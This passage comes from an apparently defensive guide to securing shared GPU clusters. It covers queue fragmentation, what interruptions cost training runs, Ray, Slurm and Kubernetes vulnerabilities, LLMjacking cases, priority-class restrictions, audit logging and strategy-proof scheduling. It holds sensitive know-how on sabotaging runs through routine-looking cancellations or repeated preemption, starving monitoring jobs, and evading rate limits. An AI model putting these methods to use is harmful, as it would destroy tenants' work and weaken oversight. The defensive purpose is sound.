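Jeon and colleagues divided the delays into two kinds. In a fair-share delay, the group had used up its quota. In a fragmentation delay, the group had quota left but the scheduler could not find enough GPUs close together. Even with a third of the GPUs free, fewer than 4.5% of the servers were completely empty. Fragmentation caused 59% of the delays for jobs of two to four GPUs, 74% for five to eight, and 98% for larger jobs. Preemption could relieve fair-share delays but did little for fragmentation delays, which is why fragmentation accounted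 for around 80% of the total waiting time, most of which would have remained under stricter quotas.

The 30.7% of jobs that failed or were killed by their users took about 55% of the GPU time. Many failures came from mistakes in users' code or settings and appeared within ten minutes. Failures of the communication layer between machines were rare, but half of them occurred after more than 23 hours. The most common failure, running out of ordinary memory, occurred 12,076 times but affected only 65 users. One engineer submitted a series of jobs with the same fault.

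The trace is nine years old and covers supervised training of fairly small models. Its waits were mostly short. In one large group, a quarter of the jobs with more than four GPUs waited at least ten minutes, whereas the median waits in the 2024 data from Alibaba and the university cluster run to hours or days. The comparison does not measure a trend, because the organisations and their rules differ, but it does show that Microsoft's waiting times are unsuitable for planning a cluster today. The finding on fragmentation has held up better, since jobs that need whole machines have become more common. According to Duan and colleagues, 70% of the pods in Alibaba's 2024 data requested all eight GPUs on a machine, 3.2 times the share in 2020.

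Failures also look different in newer records. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that one organisation used to develop language models. Jobs using 17 or more machines were 3.3% of all jobs but took 73.3% of the GPU time. Failed jobs took only 0.3% of the GPU time, while jobs that users cancelled themselves took most of it. On such a cluster, anyone who can cancel a few large jobs can destroy most of the work in progress, and the cancellations will look routine.

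*Story of Two GPUs* (2025) compares hardware faults in machines with A100 and H100 GPUs. It attributes a job's failure to a GPU error if the error appeared within the 20 seconds before the failure, and it finds that most kinds of hardware error end the job. Operators can use the same test when they suspect sabotage. A job that failed is worth investigating if there was no hardware error, software error or recorded cancellation around the time it failed.

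### What an interruption costs a training run

Training programs periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the training state from which a run can resume. If something stops the run, it loses the work done since the last checkpoint, plus the time it takes to restart:

cost of one stop = (work since last checkpoint + restart time) × GPUs held

If stops come at random moments, the lost work averages half the interval between checkpoints. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured the loss while a language model trained on 60 machines with eight GPUs each. Checkpoints were about 2.2 hours apart for most of the run. Across 23 abnormal stops, training lost an average of 0.98 hours of work and took another 33 minutes to reload the data and model. An average stop therefore wasted about 1.5 hours on 480 GPUs, or roughly 730 GPU-hours.

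These were faults and operators' own terminations, not preemptions, but a preemption without warning costs the same. They came about once every 56 hours of training. *PHOENIX* (2026) models training as periods of normal running separated by disruptions, so the share of time that produces lasting progress is:

efficiency = running time between stops ÷ (running time between stops + cost of one stop in hours)

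When the run is stopped once every 56 hours, its efficiency is about 97%. If someone with the right to preempt jobs stops it after every six hours of running, efficiency falls to 80%. If it were stopped every two and a half hours, it would never reach its next checkpoint, so it would hold 480 GPUs indefinitely and appear busy while making no progress.

More frequent checkpoints would reduce the lost work. The best interval is usually estimated as the square root of (2 × the time one save takes × the time between stops). Lablup estimated that a save took 18 seconds, which gives an interval of 45 minutes at the observed rate of stops, a third of the interval in use. With a stop every six hours, the best interval is about 15 minutes, which would raise efficiency from 80% to about 88%, including the time spent saving. Most of the remaining loss is the 33 minutes of loading, which checkpointing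 cannot reduce. An operator who expects repeated preemption should time a full restart, because faster loading may save more time than extra checkpoints.

A warning before preemption helps if the program can use it to save its work. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes WeChat-YATT, a system that attempts an extra checkpoint when online services need to take back its GPUs, and can resume on a different number of them. Cloud platforms typically give about 30 seconds' notice, according to Duan and colleagues, but Lablup's estimated save times ranged from 18 to 32 seconds, so a program can't rely on finishing a save before it is stopped.

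The stopped run must also wait to get its GPUs back, which the formula does not include. This wait delays the finished model but wastes no GPU-hours, since other jobs use the machines in the meantime. On a cluster where multi-GPU jobs wait two days, one preemption that sends a run to the back of the queue could delay it by two days but lose only an hour or two of computing. The operator should estimate both the delay and the lost computing, since a research group may care about wasted budget and a public service about the completion date.

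Low-priority work can lose far more. Alibaba sells spot instances, discounted capacity that it can take back when higher-priority tasks need it. Duan and colleagues found an average eviction rate of 49.5% over four weeks. The rate peaked at 93.5% and fell to 2.3% at quiet times. More than two-thirds of the evictions occurred when high-priority tasks claimed quota reserved for them. Anyone who can submit high-priority work, or steal an account that can, can therefore destroy other tenants' progress without cancelling their jobs.

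An operator needs to know the normal number of stops to recognise an abnormal one, and the normal number varies with scale. Lablup cites Meta's report of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. One extra stop a day would be hard to notice at that rate, but it would more than triple the usual rate on Lablup's cluster. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a useful practice in which on-call staff recorded every failure and restart in a shared logbook, with the time and the remedy.

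### How delay makes answers wrong

Delay can damage integrity without anyone tampering with the data or the model. For example, a bank might retrain its fraud detector every night on the previous day's payments. If the training job waits in the queue for a week, the detector still answers in milliseconds and every measure of availability looks healthy, but it misses fraud because criminals have changed their methods since its last training run.

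If the detector's accuracy falls steadily while its training is overdue, the harm grows faster than the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank sees 10,000 fraudulent payments a day and the detector misses an extra 1% of them for each day of delay. It misses 100 extra payments on the first day and 200 on the second. The total is 1,500 after five days and 5,500 after ten, so doubling the delay nearly quadruples the harm.

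A model's accuracy can drop suddenly, although it is convenient to assume a steady decline. A model that identifies radar signals for an air force might work well for months and then fail on the day an adversary changes its transmitters. A late update would do almost no harm before that day and a great deal afterwards. Someone who can delay the retraining job and knows when the change will come has more to gain than a tenant who fills the queue at random.

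If a safety evaluation is delayed or skipped, an untested model may be released. A team may plan to test a new model overnight and release it in the morning. If the evaluation is still waiting at 09:00, some release software may treat the lack of a reported failure as a pass and release the model. It is safer to require a recorded pass for that exact version of the model.

Under this rule, anyone who can delay the evaluation can also block the release, which keeps the old version in service even if the new one fixes a dangerous fault. Operators should name a person who can approve exceptions and require that person to record the reason, so that a full queue alone does not block a release. Small evaluation jobs need few GPUs, so putting them in a higher-priority class usually has little effect on other tenants.

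A monitoring job that samples a service's answers every hour and looks for faults raises no alarm if it never starts, so the dashboard can make a faulty service look healthy. Schedulers often give monitoring jobs low priority because no user is waiting for them, which makes them easy to starve. Operators can guard against this with an alert for missing or outdated results. The longest time a fault can go unnoticed is the interval between checks plus the queue wait and the check's run time. For an hourly check that takes ten minutes, that is 70 minutes on an idle cluster and over 13 hours with a 12-hour queue wait.

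### How long each service can wait

The table gives starting values for common kinds of work. These are judgements based on how each service operates, and each owner should replace them with the service's actual deadlines.

| Work | Delay it can usually tolerate | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| Answering live users, such as a chat assistant or a payment check | Seconds | Users give up, or staff act without the answer |
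| Replacing a crashed model server | Minutes | The remaining servers overload |
| Monitoring for faults or abuse | Minutes to an hour | Faults continue unseen |
| Nightly update of a fraud or threat detector | Hours | The detector misses new patterns |
| Safety evaluation before a release | Hours or days, until the release date | The release slips, or an untested model goes live |
| Research experiments and long training runs | Days before starting, but few repeated stops | Projects run late and GPU-hours go to waste |

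The cluster's queue matters to live users mainly when a model server has to restart or the service needs more copies.

A job's slack is the time between its submission and its deadline, minus its run time. For example, a fraud detector's nightly update that enters the queue at 22:00, runs for three hours and must finish by 06:00 has five hours of slack. In the one-server model with an average job length of half an hour, the mean wait is 2 hours at 80% utilisation and 4.5 hours at 90%. The mean wait stays within the slack until utilisation reaches about 91%, so the update seems safe below that level.

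In the same model, the chance that a job waits longer than a time t is ρ × e^(−(1 − ρ)t ÷ mean job length). At 80% utilisation, the update misses its deadline on about 11% of nights even without an attacker. At 90% it misses 33%, and at 95% it misses 58%. A tenant whose extra jobs use a tenth of the cluster's capacity, raising utilisation from 80% to 90%, therefore triples the missed updates while the average wait still looks acceptable.

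Submitting the update at 20:00 would give it seven hours of slack and cut the misses at 90% to about 22%, without using more GPUs. If that is still too many, the service needs higher priority or capacity that other tenants cannot take.

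## Control who can submit, reprioritise and cancel jobs

Raising an important job's priority protects it only if other people cannot claim the same priority or cancel the job. Seven controls determine who can do this, and their order matters because each relies on the ones before it. For example, the scheduler cannot cap a tenant's waiting jobs if it cannot tell tenants apart, and it cannot tell them apart if it accepts jobs from anyone who connects.

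### Take job interfaces off the public internet

Ray is the best-documented example of a job interface left open. Its developers intended it for private networks, and for years the interface ran any job sent to it without requiring a login. In March 2024 the security company Oligo Security reported that attackers had spent about seven months running cryptocurrency miners on exposed Ray clusters and copying passwords and keys from them, a campaign it named ShadowRay. The weakness is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2023-48022, but Anyscale, which maintains Ray, disputed the entry because Ray was behaving as designed. Because the entry was disputed, some vulnerability scanners did not flag the weakness, so a clean scan did not show that a cluster was safe.

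Oligo described a second campaign in November 2025. The attackers sent jobs through the same interface and used Ray's scheduling features to spread mining programs across each cluster. They held CPU use to about 60%, which made the machines look normally busy. Oligo also counted more than 230,000 Ray servers that anyone on the internet could reach, but that count gives little indication of how many the attackers entered.

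Attackers look for other AI services in the same way. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI services, about 972 a day. The group behind them resold access at a discount of 40% to 60%. Attempts began within hours after a server was found, so exposing a server for even one afternoon is not safe.

The remedy is to put every interface that accepts jobs on a private network and make users connect through a VPN or a login node. These interfaces include Ray's job interface, the Kubernetes control interface, Slurm's web interface, notebook servers and any gateway that routes requests to models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a similar separation in its 2024 guide to high-performance computing security, SP 800-223. The guide divides a cluster into zones for access,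 management, computing and storage, so that access to a login node does not also give a user access to the controller.

A private network blocks outsiders, but not tenants or an intruder on a researcher's laptop. Ray 2.52 fixed a flaw (CVE-2025-62593) that let a malicious web page reach a Ray interface on a developer's computer when the developer opened the page in certain browsers. The scheduler also trusts other software inside the network. In 2025, Volcano's developers fixed a flaw (CVE-2025-32777) that let a compromised helper service crash the scheduler by sending it a very large reply. Operators should therefore restrict connections between internal machines too.

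The main drawback is inconvenience, because outside collaborators need VPN accounts and automated pipelines hosted elsewhere need a separate way to connect. To check the result, someone should try to connect from an outside machine to each of the organisation's public addresses, including the IPv6 addresses, which people often forget. The test needs repeating because one new firewall rule can allow outside access again.

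### Authenticate every submission

Ray 2.52, released in November 2025, added login by token, a secret string that a user's software sends with each request. It was off by default in that release, so operators who upgraded without turning it on still had an open interface. The whole cluster initially shared one token, which kept out people who did not have it but did not show which token holder had sent a job.

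Slurm usually identifies senders through MUNGE, which makes MUNGE worth attacking. In February 2026, MUNGE's developers announced CVE-2026-25506, a flaw in the program that checks credentials on every machine. Tim Wickberg, who directs Slurm's development at NVIDIA, wrote in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)* (2026) that most Slurm installations trust MUNGE outright, so an attacker who used the flaw to get the shared key would immediately undermine Slurm's security. He told administrators to treat the flaw like one that gives a local user full control of a machine.

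Administrators at several universities said they had installed the MUNGE fix on running clusters without disturbing any jobs. Replacing a stolen key is much harder because Slurm has no safe way to do it while the cluster is working. Moving to Slurm's built-in authentication, which did not have the flaw, also requires a cluster with no running jobs. Wickberg advised against doing either as an emergency measure if the site could install the fix promptly. Operators should still rehearse a key change during planned maintenance. Otherwise, their first attempt may come during an intrusion, when a long training run is in progress and nobody is sure how long the outage will last.

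Authentication can also fail after a user has logged in correctly. Slurm's September 2026 security release fixed a fault that skipped a credential check for some files when copying them to a job's machines. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-65107*, this let a user write files to places they normally had no right to.

To check authentication, an operator can submit harmless jobs with no credential, with an expired credential, and under another user's name. The scheduler should refuse all three. The operator should run these tests from inside the cluster as well as outside, since some software trusts any machine on the same network.

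### Tie each job to a person or service

An authenticated job may still have no clear owner. If five researchers share a group account, the scheduler treats them as one user, so it cannot limit each person's usage or show which of them cancelled a run. Kubernetes normally records a job's creator only in the audit log, and only if the operator has turned that log on. An operator can add an admission rule that writes the authenticated user's name on each new job and blocks later changes to that name. The same rule can reject jobs that lack a queue label, which could otherwise bypass Kueue.

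Automated pipelines need identities of their own, as AI agents do, each with a named person responsible for it.

Binding a job to an account is less reliable evidence of who submitted it if someone else has the account's credentials, and criminals now trade AI credentials on a large scale. In a practice known as LLMjacking, they use stolen access to run AI models at the victim's expense, or resell it. Google's threat analysts and Mandiant, its incident response business, described the trade in *The Rise of LLMJacking*, which Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy* (2026) dates to 2 November 2026. Mandiant handled several such cases that year, at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. According to Google figures quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, charges in some incidents passed $100,000 in a single day, and the total at some organisations reached $1 million before they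 cut off access.

Mandiant was called in on these cases, so they are better evidence of how bad the losses can get than of how common theft is. They involve paid model services, where the victim gets a bill. On a cluster that an organisation owns, the same theft would lengthen queues without producing a bill.

Most of the intruders got in with credentials belonging to legitimate users or programs. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* lists service account keys, GitHub access tokens and active login sessions. One group collected keys from public code on GitHub and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a criminal server that sorted and validated more than 23,800 harvested secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. In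 Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), compromised identities were involved in 83% of the compromises studied.

Stolen credentials are worth less if they expire quickly. A key that never expires may still work years after a researcher pasted it into a public file. A token that lasts an hour is probably useless by the time someone sells it. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Dan Moore of the identity company FusionAuth recommends replacing static keys with short-lived ones and limiting each to the model its user needs. A second login factor also helps, but it does not stop every attack. One group that Google tracks ran a fake sign-up page where visitors pasted in data containing an active token, which let the group in without a password or a second factor.

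Short credential lifetimes cause problems for jobs that wait in the queue. If a job queues for two days, a credential issued at submission may expire before the program starts and tries to read its training data. Issuing a fresh credential when the job starts and renewing it while the job runs works better. This takes some engineering, and a failure in the renewal service can stop every job that depends on it.

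Operators can check job ownership by choosing twenty running jobs at random and trying to reach the person responsible for each. They can also disable a test account and see whether its tokens, waiting jobs and logins to compute machines stop working. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* recommends tracing sudden GPU use to a known owner and an approved project. It warns that research organisations may overlook unauthorised AI work because they already use so much computing. The advice responds to a group with suspected links to China. According to SiliconANGLE, Google suspects the group of running openly available models inside victims' cloud accounts, where the companies that sell commercial models could not monitor its prompts.

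### Separate the rights to submit, reprioritise, cancel and change quotas

Once each job has an owner, the operator can decide what that owner may do. Four rights matter most, and no ordinary account should hold all of them. The relevant controls in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, are "separation of duties" and "least privilege". SP 800-234, a 2025 NIST draft, adapts the catalogue's moderate baseline to high-performance computing, so auditors have a recognised list to work from.

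| Right | Who should hold it | What may grant it by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a job | Any enrolled tenant, person or service | A shared token or a login nobody removed |
| Cancel a job | Its owner and the operators on duty | Permission to delete anything in a shared namespace, or administrator rights on a compute machine |
| Raise a job's priority | A few named operators | A high-priority class that every team can use |
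| Change a quota | Someone who does not run jobs under it | A broad cloud role that includes quota requests |

Slurm's accounting system has several levels of delegated authority. A coordinator, often the head of a research group, can add users to one account, change limits within it and cancel its jobs. An operator can edit every account, and an administrator can change anything the scheduler controls. Delegation means that central staff at a university with 200 research groups, for example, don't have to enrol every new student themselves.

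In a security release announcement, Wickberg (2025) described CVE-2025-43904, a flaw in Slurm's permission handling that could let a coordinator promote a user to administrator. According to the release notes, a coordinator could add a user with elevated privileges. Coordinators routinely add users, so the accounting system seems to have checked whether the coordinator could add someone without properly checking what privileges the new user would have. Anyone who became an administrator this way could have cancelled any job and changed any tenant's priority or quota.

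Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-43904* (2026) rates the flaw 4.2 out of 10, or medium severity. That is fair for software in general, because the attacker must already be a coordinator. On a shared cluster, though, the number of coordinators matters more than the score. If 60 group leaders hold the role, an intruder who steals any one of their passwords could take over the queue. Some of those leaders may have left or never used the role.

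A similar flaw appeared one privilege level higher the following year. Wickberg's announcement of the September 2026 release lists a fix for CVE-2026-65140, which let an operator alter administrators' accounts in the accounting database. The release also made Slurm reject cluster names and other values that were unsafe to use in a query to that database. The database holds quotas and the usage records that fair-share relies on, so whoever runs the cluster should limit which machines can connect to it.

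Installing a patch fixes the flaw but does not remove any administrator created before the patch. After any flaw of this kind, the organisation running the cluster should list everyone who holds coordinator, operator or administrator rights and ask a responsible person to confirm each name. A review every few months, which takes an afternoon, also catches the more common problem of people who changed jobs and kept their rights.

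Version numbers alone don't show whether a package is patched, because Linux distributions often add security fixes to older versions. Debian's *CVE-2025-43904* lists a package based on Slurm 22.05 as fixed, although the oldest repaired version in SchedMD's announcement is 23.11.11. In Debian's *CVE-2026-65140*, a patched package based on version 24.11.5 is safe from the operator flaw, while one based on the much newer 26.05.3 is vulnerable. Some fixes also arrive years late. Ubuntu's *USN-8236-1* (2026) repaired Slurm flaws in May 2026 that had been numbered in 2023. Operators should look up their exact package in the distribution's security tracker, or install directly from SchedMD and take responsibility for updates.

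Kubernetes grants rights as verbs on kinds of object, such as "create jobs" or "delete pods", usually within a namespace. Its built-in administrator role for a namespace cannot change that namespace's quota, as an operator would want. A less obvious gap is that someone who can create a pod can usually run it under any service account in the same namespace, which gives the pod that account's powers. If a clean-up tool's account can delete every job in the namespace, anyone who can submit work there can effectively do the same. Operators can close this gap by keeping powerful service accounts in a namespace where tenants cannot create pods.

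Kubernetes also has a command, `kubectl auth can-i`, that reports whether an account may perform a given action. An operator can run it for one account of each type to check its rights over quotas, priority classes and other people's jobs. Trying an action directly on a test job is still worthwhile, because the command does not cover admission rules or rights that someone holds on the machine itself.

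Cloud accounts need the same separation, as one of Mandiant's cases shows. ITmedia, citing a Google report of 8 September 2026, says an intruder entered a company's Google Cloud environment using a GitHub token that a developer had exposed by mistake. The intruder turned on an AI service, created a service account with editing rights for later use, and opened the firewall to make the new systems reachable from outside. The intruder then requested a larger quota of NVIDIA RTX 6000 GPUs through Google's quota interface and ran several large machines at the company's expense. SecurityBrief adds that the larger quota was meant to keep the unauthorised AI work going.

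A quota is a weak defence if the account it limits can request an increase. Requests to raise a quota or turn on a new AI service should require a different login, held by someone who doesn't run the jobs. Mandiant found that in several incidents the intruders turned on AI services that had been off, so a company could receive a large bill for a service it had never used.

Flaws in the software between users and models can also give one person rights that the operator meant to keep separate. Help Net Security reported an intrusion in which the attacker used a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that routes requests to models, to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. An organisation that uses such a gateway should patch it as urgently as the scheduler.

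Separation slows work, since a researcher with a legitimate need must wait for someone else. If approvals take three days, people will share passwords to get around them, which is worse than the original problem. A named person on duty and temporary grants of extra rights usually keep the delay tolerable. Small teams may not have enough staff to separate everything. The rights to cancel other people's jobs and change quotas are then the ones to separate first, because they affect every tenant.

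### Restrict high-priority classes

In Kubernetes, a priority class is a named number that an administrator defines for the whole cluster. When a user submits a pod with the name of a class, the control software looks up the number and writes it into the pod. Administrators can create classes with numbers up to one billion. Kubernetes reserves higher numbers for its own essential components.

Waiting pods with higher priority numbers come first in the scheduler's queue, and a pod that fits nowhere can displace running pods with lower numbers. According to Kubernetes' documentation on pod priority and preemption, the scheduler looks for a machine where removing lower-priority pods would make enough room. It tries to remove as few of them as it can, and prefers machines where the pods it must remove have the lowest priority. The pods it removes get 30 seconds' warning by default and then stop.

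Suppose every machine in a cluster has eight GPUs and runs four research pods with two GPUs each, all at priority 1,000. Someone submits a pod that needs four GPUs at priority 100,000. No machine has four free GPUs, so the scheduler removes two research pods from one machine. If both belonged to a training run spread over 64 GPUs, the whole run stalls because it needs all its pods, and its other 60 GPUs do no useful work until it restarts.

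The standard Kubernetes permission system doesn't control who may use a priority class, so by default anyone who can create a pod can request the highest class available. The Kubernetes documentation warns that on a cluster with untrusted users, a malicious user could create pods at the highest priorities, evicting other pods or keeping them from starting. It recommends using quotas to prevent this.

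A Kubernetes quota can apply to one priority class, so an administrator might let the fraud detection team use up to 16 GPUs in the class "production". But namespaces without a quota for that class can still use it without limit. To prevent this, the administrator must also configure the control software to treat the class as restricted, so that it refuses any pod that requests "production" in a namespace without a matching quota.

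Customers of a managed cloud service may not be able to change that setting. They can instead give every namespace a quota of zero for the restricted class, raise it only for approved teams, and automatically add the zero quota to each new namespace. An admission policy that checks the class against a list of namespaces also works.

Kueue has its own priority classes, which order the jobs waiting for quota and can affect which jobs it evicts. A Kubernetes quota on pod priority does not restrict the use of these classes. The operator needs an admission rule for the label that selects a Kueue class. Without one, a tenant who cannot use a high pod priority may still move jobs to the front of Kueue's queue.

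Some jobs should move ahead in the queue without displacing running work. An administrator can mark a priority class as non-preempting, so its pods move up the queue but wait for GPUs to become free. This suits small evaluation jobs that must finish before a release, but not a replacement for a crashed model server, which cannot wait for a research job to end.

The equivalent step in Slurm is to list which accounts may use each high-tier partition and service class, and which users may create reservations. Service-class restrictions take effect only if the administrator has turned on enforcement.

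An operator can test the restriction by submitting a tiny pod or job from an ordinary account in each high-priority class, including those reserved for the system. Every request should fail at submission. If the scheduler accepts a request and leaves it waiting, the restriction has not worked, and the pod might displace someone's work when the cluster fills up. The test should therefore run on a quiet cluster, or with a request too small to displace anything.

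Controlling access to the top priority class takes ongoing administrative work. Each team will believe that its work is urgent, and once half the jobs are in the top class, the class no longer distinguishes urgent jobs from the rest. Recording a reason and an end date for each grant of access helps administrators limit its use.

### Cap pending jobs for each tenant

A GPU quota limits how many GPUs a tenant can hold, but not how many jobs it can queue. By default, Slurm's controller keeps at most 10,000 jobs in memory, including some that have recently finished, and refuses new jobs from everyone once it reaches that limit. A tenant with a small GPU quota and no cap on submissions could therefore block other tenants from submitting jobs without running any itself.

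With 20 tenants, a cap of 400 submitted jobs per tenant allows 8,000 in total and leaves some room for finished jobs. With 100 tenants, the same cap allows 40,000, so the operator would need a lower cap or a higher limit for the whole cluster. A user can reach the cap with a single command by submitting a job array, which is a set of similar jobs, because Slurm counts every task in the array.

Caps can restrict honest users. A team that starts a tuning exercise with 128 short runs would immediately hit a cap of 100, and on the Jean Zay supercomputer at least half of all jobs came in bursts of over 100. The operator can set each tenant's cap somewhat above its largest queue over the past few months. Slurm also has a gentler option, which lets tenants submit many jobs but lets only a set number of each user's waiting jobs gain priority with age.

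Kubernetes can cap the number of job objects in a namespace. The count includes finished jobs that nobody has deleted, so even a team with few active jobs may be unable to submit new ones. Automatic deletion of old jobs prevents this, but it loses their records unless those are saved elsewhere first.

Preventing a flood of refused requests requires a separate rate limit. Slurm has a token-bucket limit for each user, which the administrator has to turn on. With the default settings, a user can send 30 requests at once and then two per second.

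The stolen-access cases show which limits still work during an attack. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a May 2026 case from the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker could not at first use the victim's AI models, but then obtained elevated permissions and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, about 1,700 a second, before a rate limit slowed the traffic. In one of Google's cases, an attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second, and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs.

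A limit of 100 requests per second would have cut the first attack by more than 90% but would not have reduced the second. Calls in the second attack cost about $2 each on average, so limiting spending or the number of tokens processed would have done far more than limiting the number of calls. The equivalent for a cluster is a limit on GPU-hours, because 50 jobs that each run for 24 hours on eight GPUs do much more harm than 1,000 that each run for a minute on one.

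Limits should also apply to the tenant, meaning the project or department that pays, because a per-account cap starts afresh with each new account. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's account of an attacker who got round rate limits by continually creating and deleting short-lived service accounts. Creating accounts should therefore be a separate right.

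According to Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills*, Google automatically raised users' strict spending caps as their usage grew. An account could move to a higher tier after 30 days and $1,000 of total use, and higher tiers allowed between $20,000 and $100,000. Automatic increases help a growing business, but they also let a thief spend more. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* describes an attacker who used a forgotten public key to send 60,000 requests and went far past a $1,400 cap. Operators should also check whether their budget stops spending or only sends an email.

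Operators can test each limit by deliberately exceeding it from a test tenant. They can submit one job more than the cap allows, split the same number of jobs between two accounts in one project, and confirm that other tenants can still submit during the test. Spending limits need a test with a cap of a few dollars, because the longer billing lags behind use, the further an attacker can overspend. Some Google customers waited up to 36 hours for detailed usage data.

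### Log every change

The controls so far depend on settings that authorised people can change, so the operator needs a record of every cancellation, every new account, and every change to priorities, quotas, priority classes or roles. A useful entry gives the person or service responsible, the time, the job or setting, the old and new values, and the reason if the site requires one. New accounts are easy to overlook because their names can be misleading. In one of Google's cases, an intruder created a backdoor account that looked like an internal cost-cutting tool.

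Slurm records administrative changes in several places. The accounting database lists changes to users, accounts and limits, and who made each one. Changes to a single job's priority go into the controller's log. Neither records which line of a configuration file someone edited, so an operator who wants to notice a changed fair-share weight should keep the files in version control and regularly compare them with the configuration the controller is using.

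Kubernetes writes no audit log until an administrator supplies a policy, which sets the level of detail. At the "metadata" level, the log shows who changed a quota and when, but not the new value. The "request" level also includes the submitted change, but takes more storage. A sensible compromise is to record full requests for quotas, priority classes, roles and Kueue's queues, and only metadata for the much larger number of routine actions. The operator should also keep objects that store passwords at the metadata level, because full requests can include the passwords.

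How long to keep the logs depends on how long intruders stay hidden. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time before a victim discovered an intruder, or learned of one from someone else, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. If a cluster deletes its logs after two weeks, the record of how the intruder got in will be gone in about half of cases. Long espionage campaigns contributed to the rise, and a research or defence cluster may attract them, so keeping logs for a year is more reasonable. Logs of changes are small compared with training data, so a year of them costs little to store.

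To test the log, one person can change a test job's priority, raise a test quota by one GPU and cancel a test job, without telling the colleague who reads the records. The colleague should be able to use the copy on a separate machine to find who made each change, when they made it, and the old and new values. If the log shows only "root" or a shared administrator account, it doesn't identify the person who made the changes.

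## Choose queue rules that reward honest requests

Permissions and caps limit what a tenant can submit, but schedulers still act on what the tenant declares about a job, such as how long it will run, how many GPUs it needs and how urgent it is. If a false declaration gets a job started sooner, honest users lose out, and many will start lying too. Researchers call an allocation rule strategy-proof if no tenant can gain by misreporting its needs. Most queue rules in everyday use are not fully strategy-proof, so an operator should know which false declarations each rule rewards.

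### What a false declaration gains

Strict first-come-first-served scheduling gives tenants little reason to lie about their jobs. The scheduler ignores length and urgency, and a tenant that overstates a job's size only waits longer for enough machines to come free. Tenants can still manipulate arrival time by queuing a placeholder days before their code is ready and loading the real work when the job starts. Strict arrival order also causes head-of-line blocking, and the usual remedy, backfill, makes declared length matter again.

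Shortest-job-first keeps the average wait low, but it strongly rewards lying about length. If jobs of 2, 3 and 8 hours are waiting for one machine at noon, in honest order they start at 12:00, 14:00 and 17:00. If the owner of the 8-hour job declares one hour, that job starts at noon and the others start at 20:00 and 22:00. Stopping jobs at their declared limit does not fully solve this, because a program that saves its progress can run as eight accurately declared one-hour jobs, all of which still go ahead of the 2-hour job.

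Fair-share is harder to manipulate with false job lengths and sizes if the scheduler measures each tenant's use by the GPUs its jobs held and how long they held them. Understating a job's length then doesn't reduce the recorded use, and overstating its size lowers the tenant's future priority. But fair-share reacts slowly to a new tenant's use. In Slurm's older formula, the fair-share factor is 2 raised to the power of minus (the tenant's portion of recent use ÷ its allotted portion). In the always-busy four-machine cluster from earlier, with five tenants on equal shares and the seven-day half-life, a tenant with no past use would still outrank the language team's waiting job after running one-machine jobs back to back for three days, if the other teams' fair-share points stayed the same.

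Urgency is easy to claim and hard to check, since often only the job's owner knows when they need the result. If urgent jobs use no more of a tenant's allocation than normal ones, every tenant has a reason to mark its jobs urgent. Some supercomputing centres therefore deduct more of the allocation for each hour of an urgent job. If an urgent GPU-hour counts double, a tenant with 1,000 GPU-hours a month can run only 500 urgently, so it has a reason to save the high-priority class for work that needs it. This doesn't deter a tenant that does not expect to use its full allocation, so the operator still needs to restrict access to the high-priority classes.

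### Dominant resource fairness

An equal share of CPUs is little use to a tenant that mainly needs memory. Ali Ghodsi and colleagues introduced dominant resource fairness (DRF) in 2011 to divide several resources among tenants with different needs. A tenant's dominant resource is the one where its use makes up the largest fraction of the cluster's total, and DRF equalises these fractions across tenants as far as possible.

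The standard example has 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, which is one ninth of the CPUs and two ninths of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, so B's dominant resource is CPU, at one third per task. If A runs x tasks and B runs y, equal dominant shares require:

2x ÷ 9 = y ÷ 3, so y = 2x ÷ 3

The CPUs run out when x + 3y = 9, which gives x = 3 and y = 2. A holds 12 of the 18 GB and B holds 6 of the 9 CPUs, two thirds each. Another 4 GB stays free, but neither user can use it without a CPU. The scheduler reaches this result by repeatedly offering the next task to whichever user has the lower dominant share.

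Overstating does not help B. If B claims 4 CPUs per task, DRF still brings both users to two thirds. B receives 6 CPUs but only 1.5 GB of memory, because it has asked for less memory per CPU. That is enough for one and a half real tasks, and B had two before. (The arithmetic treats tasks as divisible. On a cluster ten times the size, the honest result is 30 tasks for A and 20 for B, and this lie leaves B with 15.)

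B cannot gain by lying. Whatever B claims, both users end up with the same dominant share. If that share is two thirds or less, B holds at most 6 CPUs, enough for two tasks. If it is more than two thirds, A holds more than 12 GB, so A is running more than three tasks and using more than three CPUs, which leaves fewer than six for B. Either way, B cannot run more than two tasks. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that no user can gain by lying, however many users and resources there are.

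The proof assumes that each task needs its resources in fixed proportions and that the system holds tasks to what they declared, and an operator should check both conditions. On a Slurm site without device confinement enabled, for instance, a job that requested one GPU may also be able to use another job's, so users can gain by understating their needs. DRF also ignores run time and urgency, so a tenant can hold its share for longer by submitting long jobs. On AI clusters, the GPU is usually everyone's dominant resource, in which case DRF divides the GPUs equally. Volcano offers DRF as a plug-in, and Kueue's fair-sharing mode uses a related measure to compare how much each queue has borrowed.

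| Rule | False length | False size | False urgency | Extra accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
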